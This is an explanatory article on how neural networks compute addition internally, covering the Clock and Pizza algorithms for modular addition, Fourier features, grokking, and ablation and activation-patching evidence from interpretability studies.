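# Familiar tasks computed by unfamiliar algorithms in neural networks

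## What it means for a network to add in its own way

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of them can add whole numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside such networks, have found that some reach the usual answers by unfamiliar steps. Some small networks add by rotating angles, and some language models represent a number as positions on several circles.

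The addition method that most people learn at school works on digits, from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds the units (6 + 9 = 15), writes the 5 and carries the 1, then adds the tens and the carried 1 (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. A network that outputs 95 may not represent the 3 and the 6 separately, and it may have no step that corresponds to carrying. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that built the language model Claude, describes a mechanism Claude uses for 36 + 59 that is neither the longhand method nor recall from a huge memorised addition table.

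A function pairs inputs with outputs, as addition pairs (36, 59) with 95. An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, explained the difference in his book *Vision* (1982) with a supermarket cash register. The register computes addition, and facts about addition, such as that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, hold however we write the numbers. To carry out the addition, the register needs a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on that representation, such as Arabic numerals with carrying. As Marr noted, the choice of algorithm often depends heavily on the representation. Even a fixed representation usually allows several algorithms. A child and a cash register may run the same algorithm on very different hardware.

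A network may compute the same function as a child who is adding, but differ in representation and algorithm as well as in hardware. Correct answers alone cannot show whether the representation and algorithm differ, since every correct algorithm produces them. Errors are more informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

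### Addition on a clock face

Much of the research uses a simpler kind of sum than 36 + 59. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the hours wrap round at 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) and call it modular addition. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, work through the clock example using angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 hours make 300 degrees and 3 hours make 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

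Modular addition suits experiments because it has a finite number of possible inputs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo p = 113, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. A researcher can run the network on all of them and record all its internal activations. Modular addition is also part of ordinary addition. For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 is 6 + 9 mod 10, which is the units column of the school method without the carry.

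### From token to answer

A person who reads "36" sees two digits and has some sense of the number's size, but a network starts with neither. Its input is a token, a unit of text that works as an arbitrary label. Nanda and colleagues presented each number to their network as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. Every number is equally far from every other in this form, so nothing in the input puts 36 closer to 37 than to 90.

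Language models also receive many numbers as single tokens. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), GPT-J has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, Pythia-6.9B for each from 0 to 557, and Llama-3.1-8B for each from 0 to 999. The school method adds digits column by column, so a model can't apply it to these numbers unless some earlier step recovers the digits from the tokens.

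The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a transformer, the design behind current language models, but it has only one layer. Its input is the token for a, the token for b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign.

1. A table replaces each token with a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. The entries start out random and training adjusts them. This list begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position to which the later parts add their outputs.
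2. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Only attention moves information between positions, so this is where the two operands first meet.
3. An MLP layer of 512 neurons works on the combined vector. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Engineers call this rule ReLU.
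4. Two further tables of weights turn the neurons' activity into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The highest score wins.

If x stands for the vector at the equals sign after attention, steps 3 and 4 come to

logits ≈ W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · x),

where each W is a table of numbers that training has set. The design itself contains no rule for adding. With other entries in the tables, the same network could compute subtraction. Larger models repeat attention and MLP many times over (GPT-J has 28 layers), but the broad route is similar: attention brings the operands to the last token of the question, and the layers after that produce the sum and the logits.

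### Remainders and circles

A network without digits needs some other representation, and one that researchers keep finding is a remainder code. It identifies a number by the remainders it leaves on division by several other numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by an interpretability company about Llama-3.1-8B, gives the example of 17, which is 1 mod 2, 2 mod 5, 7 mod 10 and 17 mod 100. Such a code is convenient for adding, because each remainder of the sum depends only on the matching remainders of the operands. For 36 + 59 it works out like this:

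| Number | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| Sum, with each column wrapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Nothing passes from one column to the next, so a network can work on all of them at once.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two divisors share a factor larger than 1, each set of remainders belongs to exactly one whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the product of the divisors. For example, 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other whole number below 105 leaves the same three remainders.

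The divisors 2, 5 and 10 do not meet the condition, since 10 shares a factor with each of the others. The remainder mod 10 follows from the other two. For example, an odd number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. All three remainders repeat every ten numbers, so 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97 have the same remainders, 1, 2 and 7. Periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore determine only a number's last digit. The tens digit has to come from something else, which could be a longer period such as 100 or a direct measure of size, like the straight line in the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

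Inside a network a remainder usually takes the form of a point on a circle. For a period T, the number n turns through n/T of a full circle, and the point where it stops has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

With T = 10, the number 17 goes round the circle 1.7 times and stops at 252 degrees, at the point (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 7 and 27 stop at the same point. Researchers call a coordinate that varies with the number in this way a Fourier feature. Two angles that add up to more than a full turn end at the correct remainder without any extra step, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a "circle-wrapping trick". A straight scale from 0 to 9 would lack this property because 9 and 0 would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the wrapped count. With T = 2, whole numbers fall on only two points, one for even numbers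 and one for odd.

It is less clear why a model would keep the small circles when a circle of period 100 already separates every number below 100. Goodfire treats this as something of an open question and suggests that large circles are imprecise. This is plausible because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. A slightly noisy reading of the largest circle might place a sum near 95, and the smaller circles would then rule out 94 and 96.

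To add two numbers represented as points on a circle, the network needs an operation that combines the two points into the point for the sum. Adding their coordinates does not work. On a clock face with T = 12, for example, the number 3 lies at (0, 1). Adding that point to itself gives (0, 2), which is off the circle, while 6 lies at (−1, 0). The Clock algorithm combines the points by multiplying sines and cosines, but it is not the only procedure that works.

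### Testing a proposed algorithm

Evidence for an algorithm usually begins with a pattern in the embeddings. Researchers apply a Fourier transform to the embeddings of all the numbers, in order, to measure how strongly they repeat at each period. A peak at period 10 suggests that the numbers lie on a circle that repeats every 10. Researchers may also train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property such as the last digit from the embedding.

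The next step is ablation, in which researchers overwrite part of the network's activity and observe what breaks. They can replace it with zeros or with the average activity over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, somewhat prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for a network. Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies. A frequency here is the number of times a circle goes round as n runs through all 113 values. Removing any one of five frequencies from the logits raised the network's error significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence that the network uses these five frequencies to compute its answer and that the rest is noise.

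Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the network on 36 + 59 and saves the vector at a chosen place, then runs it on 12 + 59 and overwrites the vector at that place with the saved one. If the answer changes from 71 to 95, that place carries the first operand in a form that the rest of the network uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark made the test stricter by inserting the vector that their formula for numbers predicted instead of the saved one, so that a wrong formula would fail to restore the right answer.

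These experiments are easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring correct activity in a broken run shows what is sufficient for the answer, whereas inserting wrong activity into a good run shows what is necessary. If either of two components can do a job alone, each is sufficient, but breaking only one changes nothing. Some networks also have backup components that become active only when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, enough to make an important part look minor. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of altering the prompt and scoring the result could lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

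To measure how much of the network's behaviour the proposed algorithm reproduces, Nanda and colleagues wrote down a formula with one term for each of the five frequencies. They compared it with all 1.4 million logits of the network with p = 113 (113 scores for each of 12,769 questions), and it accounted for 95% of their variation. The size of an explanation also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by one that recovers 80% of a model's performance from 1% of its components than by one that recovers 90% from 10% of them.

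### Patterns that play no part in the answer

A visible pattern is by itself weak evidence of a network's algorithm, because networks contain patterns that they do not use. The embedding table of Nanda and colleagues' network shows six clear frequencies, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in the embeddings of a network trained with p = 59. Three of the circles were enough to get 99.7% of the sums right, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. They conjecture that the second set formed early in training to make up for weaknesses in the first, and later went unused but stayed visible. Even the circles that a network does use do not show which algorithm it runs, since Zhong and colleagues trained a second network that also had circular embeddings but combined them by a different procedure.

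Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that a peak in the Fourier transform at some period does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder after division by that period. They trained networks of several designs on the same text and examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. All had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings. It stayed at chance on those of an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10.

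Their proof that this can happen uses a construction that is easy to try with two-digit numbers. Each number gets a value equal to the sum of its digits. The average value differs from one last digit to the next, which is enough to produce a peak at period 10. But 17, 26 and 35 all get the value 8, so the value doesn't determine the last digit.

A successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it for a given task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B has a clear, readable representation of the months on a circle, but does not use it to work out which month comes six months after August. The model instead adds 6 and 8 as plain numbers, in a code with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts the result to a month. In patching experiments, copying activity from the sum 6 + 8 into questions about months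 tended to make the model answer February, and copying activity from the August question into ordinary sums tended to make it output 14.

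## Modular addition by rotating angles

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add modulo 113. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe this study as the first interpretability work on the task. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads the answer off the result. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock algorithm.

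### Training and grokking

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800 sums, and was tested on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each one pass through all the training sums. It included weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so weights stay large only where they reduce the network's errors enough to offset that pull.

The network quickly got all the training sums right, but it failed on the test sums until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This abrupt improvement on new examples, long after a network has fit its training examples, is called grokking. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues later studied the network's inner workings to explain it.

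### Working through 40 + 90

The sum of 40 and 90 is 130, which is 17 mod 113. The algorithm reaches 17 in four steps, and does the first three separately for each frequency k. The angle between neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle is w = 2πk/113. The numbers below are for k = 1, which is the easiest to follow, although this network does not use it.

1. The embedding table turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into the pair cos(wb), sin(wb). At k = 1, the number 40 lies at 127.4 degrees, with coordinates (−0.608, 0.794), and 90 lies at 286.7 degrees, with coordinates (0.288, −0.958).
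2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two pairs into the pair for the summed angle, by the school identities
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
 For 40 and 90 this gives (0.586, 0.811), the point at 54.2 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2, and 17 lies at 54.2 degrees too.
3. Each candidate answer c receives the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc). The score is 1 if c is the right answer and falls as c moves away from it round the circle.
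4. The output tables add up the scores from all the frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the question. In step 3, the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question, so the output tables can store them as fixed weights.

### Why the network adds several frequencies

At k = 1, the correct answer 17 scores 1, and its neighbours 16 and 18 score 0.998. The correct answer still has the highest score, but the network exponentiates its logits to get probabilities, so its confidence depends on the gaps between logits. To make 17 a thousand times as probable as 18, it would have to multiply these scores by about 4,500. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalises.

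At k = 52, neighbouring numbers are 165.7 degrees apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle, so 18 scores about −0.97. But this frequency has its own near-ties. Fifty steps of 165.7 degrees end within 3.2 degrees of the starting point, so 67 and 80, which are 50 places from 17 in either direction, score 0.998. Those two score −0.94 at k = 1, so adding the scores from both frequencies removes both sets of near-ties, although 19 still scores 1.87 out of a possible 2.

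The network's five frequencies are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some of the candidates for 40 + 90 score as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

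The circle for k = 14 repeats about every 8 numbers, so it barely separates 17 from 25 or 33. The circle for k = 35 gives a low score to 25 but not to 33, and the circle for k = 52 lowers 33's total. Among the wrong answers, 33 ties for the highest total with 1, which is equally far from 17 on the other side. The right answer now leads the runner-up by 2.4 instead of 0.002, so multiplying the scores by 3 is enough to make it a thousand times as probable. Nanda and colleagues describe this as interference between waves, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

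The particular frequencies a network uses seem to depend on chance. In four further runs that differed only in their random starting weights, Nanda and colleagues found three or four key frequencies each time, but a different set in each run. The number of frequencies is more predictable. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network draws its frequencies at random, a number proportional to log p is enough for a good margin. In the networks they trained, with moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Networks that used a single frequency were rare and appeared at the edge of the training settings they searched.

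### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The circles in the embeddings are consistent with several algorithms, so the main evidence for this one comes from later parts of the network. The two tables of weights after the MLP layer act together as one. If the network uses this algorithm, the combined table should need only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from those ten patterns, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the table's size.

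Each pattern has a matching direction in the activity of the neurons, and the algorithm predicts what that direction should carry. For the cosine pattern at k = 14, it should carry some multiple of cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). The measured activity was mostly

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The two coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. Across the ten directions, a single term in cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation. The match with the identity is probably the most specific evidence in the study, since a network that combined circular embeddings in some other way would not obviously produce those coefficients.

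The activity of individual neurons is also consistent with this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Neurons that respond to a given frequency contribute only to the cosine and sine patterns of that frequency, so the network runs five largely separate calculations in parallel and adds the results.

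The ablations test whether the network depends on these parts by measuring loss, the quantity that training reduces. Loss is close to zero when the network gives almost all the probability to the right answer, and 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly among 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activity of the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
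| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |

The improvements in this table are less impressive than they look, because the unaltered network already answers almost every question correctly and with high confidence. The loss of 5.27 without the ten directions is more informative. It is worse than the loss from giving every answer equal probability, so nothing else the MLP layer computes helps the network get the answer.

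Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with other moduli, other amounts of training data and a second layer. They report that every network that trained with weight decay and learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm. The sum of cosines fit some networks less well than others. In one network that trained on 80% of the pairs and had only two key frequencies, it explained 63.9% of the variation in the logits. Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. Some of these had embeddings spread over many frequencies, and the cosines explained a little over 70% of the variation in their logits.

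### How the algorithm forms during training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back and measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. One measure is how well the network performs when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. Another is how well it performs on its training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. The removal should barely affect a network that has memorised those sums, since memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

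The measures divide the run into three phases:

- Up to about epoch 1,400 the network memorises. Removing the key frequencies makes little difference.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the Fourier circuit forms. Performance on both the training and the test sums stays flat, but the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies, and the weights shrink overall.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000 the memorised solution disappears. The total size of the weights drops sharply, and test performance suddenly improves.

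The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after thousands of epochs of gradual change. While both solutions are present, the memorised one spoils the answers to new questions. Nanda and colleagues attribute its removal to weight decay, which penalises large weights, because the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller ones. Their other experiments are consistent with this. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never grokked. With regularisation, networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalised almost at once, and with 10% or 20% they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

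*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. It also notes the limitation that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Their account also does not explain why training produces sines and cosines, a question that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes as still not fully answered.

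### The multiplication step

The evidence is strong for the inputs and outputs of step 2, but how the network multiplies is less clear. Its layers mostly form weighted sums, which cannot turn cos(wa) and cos(wb) into their product.

Attention offers one way. An attention head at the equals sign takes a weighted average of information from a and b, and the weights can themselves depend on a and b. For each head, Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a was close to

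0.5 + γ·[cos(w(a+θ)) − cos(w(b+θ))],

where γ and θ are constants, with the rest of the weight going to b. The head multiplies these weights by the information it copies. If that information also consists of cosines and sines at the same frequency, the output contains products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb).

Only two of the four heads work like this, one for k = 35 and one for k = 52. In the other two, the varying parts of the weights cancel out, and together the two heads only strengthen all five frequencies. The MLP layer must therefore produce the products for k = 14, 41 and 42. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activity contains such products, but they did not work out how the neurons compute them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticize the study for describing what enters and leaves the MLP layer while treating the layer itself as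 a black box. They explain an MLP layer in detail, but for networks that run the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

Neurons could multiply two values by adding them and then applying a nonlinear function. For example, the square of a sum, (u + v)², contains the product term 2uv. ReLU is also nonlinear, and applying it to a sum of two waves produces product terms along with unwanted ones. A group of neurons that respond at staggered angles can then cancel much of the unwanted part.

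Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary, trainable attention first add the coordinates of the two points. They looked at the input to the MLP neurons. If attention had added the angles, then for each frequency the inputs for all possible questions should lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. Instead they filled a disc, as they would if attention had only added the coordinates. The disc appeared in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, and in many others that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained. They conclude that the Clock circuit, in the form Zhong and colleagues gave it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

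This is a serious objection to the idea that attention does the multiplying, but it does not affect most of the earlier findings. The experiments all used p = 59 and did not examine the original network, which used p = 113. The argument assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. The two multiplying heads in the original network would break that assumption at k = 35 and k = 52, so running the same test on that network would be informative. The two sets of results may not conflict at the other three frequencies, since both fit a network that adds in attention and multiplies in the MLP layer. The measurements at the output, where the network scores each candidate c by cosines of a + b − c, do not depend on where the multiplication happens.

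### The same circuit in a larger task

A network trained only on sums could be a special case. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". To answer, the network has to find the value of b and then add 19.

The network learned plain addition first and the use of letters later. In the finished network, attention finds the numbers that the letters stand for and passes them to the same MLP layer that handles plain sums. When b stands for 17, the vector entering that layer for b + 19 is nearly the same as for 17 + 19. When the researchers isolated the addition circuit and ran it on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% of the sums right.

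Exoo and colleagues equate this circuit with the Fourier circuits of earlier work, and they show one neuron whose input closely matches the predicted sum of two waves. The vector entering the MLP layer was almost exactly the sum of one contribution from each number, and probes could predict the answer only after that layer. So in this network, attention brings the numbers together and the MLP layer does the multiplication. The analysis mainly covers a single training run, but it shows that a network can reuse a Fourier addition circuit for sums whose operands it must first look up.

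## Other procedures for the same modular sum

The Clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines, which is awkward for a network whose layers mostly form weighted sums. Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they held the attention weights constant, so every head copied equally from a and b, and only the MLP layer could do anything nonlinear. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles and got all the sums right, but they scored candidate answers differently. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm and the one with constant attention used a procedure they named the Pizza algorithm.

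### Adding through the midpoint

The Clock algorithm moves around the edge of the circle, while the Pizza algorithm works inside it. On the circle with k = 1, the Pizza algorithm would compute 40 + 90 modulo 113 as follows.

1. The embedding table places 40 at 127.4 degrees and 90 at 286.7 degrees, as in the Clock.
2. Attention averages the two points. Their midpoint is (−0.160, −0.082), which lies 0.18 from the centre in the direction of 207.1 degrees.
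3. The MLP layer doubles the direction and keeps the distance. Twice 207.1 degrees is 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 17.
4. The output tables compare this point with the point for each candidate answer and add up the scores from all the circles.

The midpoint's angle has to be doubled because the midpoint of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The area closest to that line forms two thin, opposite slices that meet at the centre. Doubling the angle gives both slices the same direction, because the 180 degrees between them become a full turn.

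The algebra also shows where the Pizza's scores differ from the Clock's. With w = 2πk/p, two school identities give

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2)
sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2)·sin(w(a+b)/2).

Half of each sum is a coordinate of the midpoint. The midpoint's distance from the centre is therefore |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the same as |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. Step 3 leaves that distance alone, so candidate c receives the score

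|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends only on how far apart the two operands are.

A network can approximately double an angle by using absolute values instead of multiplication. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t. The absolute value of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate minus that of its vertical coordinate is therefore roughly the horizontal coordinate of the doubled point. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the vertical coordinate. The method is imprecise enough that for 40 + 90 it gives 55.9 degrees, which is slightly closer to the angle for 18 than to the angle for 17, the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this method in their network.

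### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. The two pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so no later step can recover the sum from the midpoint. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the extra factor falls to 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite, and the right answer barely stands out from the others.

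Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The three main circles in the constant-attention network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The factor for three differences between the operands is:

| Difference a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

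Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing everything from the embeddings except chosen circles. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. They also report 99.7% for the three main circles, perhaps because the two selections differed. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and with one, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

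The constant-attention network had also formed a second remedy, in which each main circle had a companion with twice the frequency. Doubling every angle brings opposite points together, so their midpoint lies on the rim of the companion circle, where it is easy to read. This midpoint is directly opposite the point for the right answer, so the network has to subtract the companion's contribution. These companions are the three extra circles that contributed little to the finished network's answers.

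### Telling the two procedures apart

Gradient symmetry, one of two measures Zhong and colleagues used to classify networks, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza averages the embeddings, so it treats the two alike. The Clock multiplies numbers from them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and its response should be asymmetric. Gradient symmetry was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one. The high value is good evidence against the Clock in the constant-attention network, but weaker evidence for the Pizza, because constant attention makes near-symmetry almost inevitable.

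The other measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference with how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means the score depends mostly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

The closest match came from isolating each main circle of the constant-attention network and comparing all 205,379 scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of their variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence for the Clock formula, because the two formulas are so similar that it would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula perfectly.

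To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention weights that blended constant and ordinary ones. Networks with mostly constant attention tended towards the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. They also suggest that some networks near the boundary use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

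### How neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the MLP layer and showed that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues explained this doubling as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

Take all the neurons that work on one frequency. Each responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a certain direction φ, and pushes the output towards the direction 2φ. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, this doubling held almost exactly, and the neurons' directions were spread roughly evenly round the circle. If h = w(a+b)/2 is the direction of the midpoint, the sum over neurons approximates the integral

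∫ ReLU(cos(h − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c)),

taken over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total is the Clock's score, which the distance of the midpoint from the centre then scales down. The more evenly the neurons cover the circle, the better the estimate.

For the four frequencies in that network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also proved, from the weights alone and without trying every input, that the error was at most 48% to 70%. Those limits are loose, but any limit below 100% means that the explanation captures something about the layer. They trained 150 more networks with other random seeds, and the explanation fits most of the 151. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same frequency, and for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks the measured errors were under 10%.

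One of Yip and colleagues' results seems to contradict the classification. When they fitted both formulas to the complete scores of their constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula 86%. They traced this to weak secondary responses. For instance, a neuron that works mainly on frequency 12 also responds slightly at frequency 24. The secondary response raises the score of the right answer when the operands are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weak. The companion circles compensate in the same way, but here the effect on the scores is visible.

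### Majority voting and false peaks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the cooperation between neurons as a majority vote. They trained an attention-free network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, using all possible pairs. As in the Pizza, its neurons receive the sum of the two embeddings. Each neuron's output contains a wave that peaks at the right answer, plus two unwanted waves whose positions depend on that neuron's preferred direction. Because these directions are spread evenly, the unwanted waves cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs, leaving the wave that peaks at the right answer.

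The cancellation leaves one flaw, which is easiest to see if the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| then becomes its square, and the score for candidate c at one frequency is

½·cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b−c)).

The first term raises the score of a + b, but the other two raise the scores of 2a and 2b. He and colleagues proved that when a network uses every frequency equally, the terms sum to a peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the highest peak is at 14, with lower peaks at 10 and 18. The right answer always scores highest, and with large enough weights the network can assign it as high a probability as training requires.

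Squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU here. He et al. replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every sum right with |x|, x² or x⁴. With x or x³, which change sign when their input does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the test suggests that only the |x| part matters.

The first term of the formula with squares is the Clock's score. A companion circle with a minus sign contributes exactly the waves at 2a and 2b, with the opposite sign, so the right amount of it cancels the false peaks and leaves only the Clock's score. A network can therefore average two points, as in the Pizza, and still produce the Clock's scores. This fits the 98% that Yip and colleagues measured.

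### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the one number in the right coset for every divisor.

With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron still responds strongly to 0, 6 and 12, but a little less with each step. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. *interpreting modular addition in mlps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example of a neuron adding with these sets. The neuron might respond when a is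 about 1 mod 5 and b is about 2 mod 5, and raise the scores of all answers that are about 3 mod 5. Neurons at other frequencies raise the scores of other sets, and the right answer is where these sets overlap.

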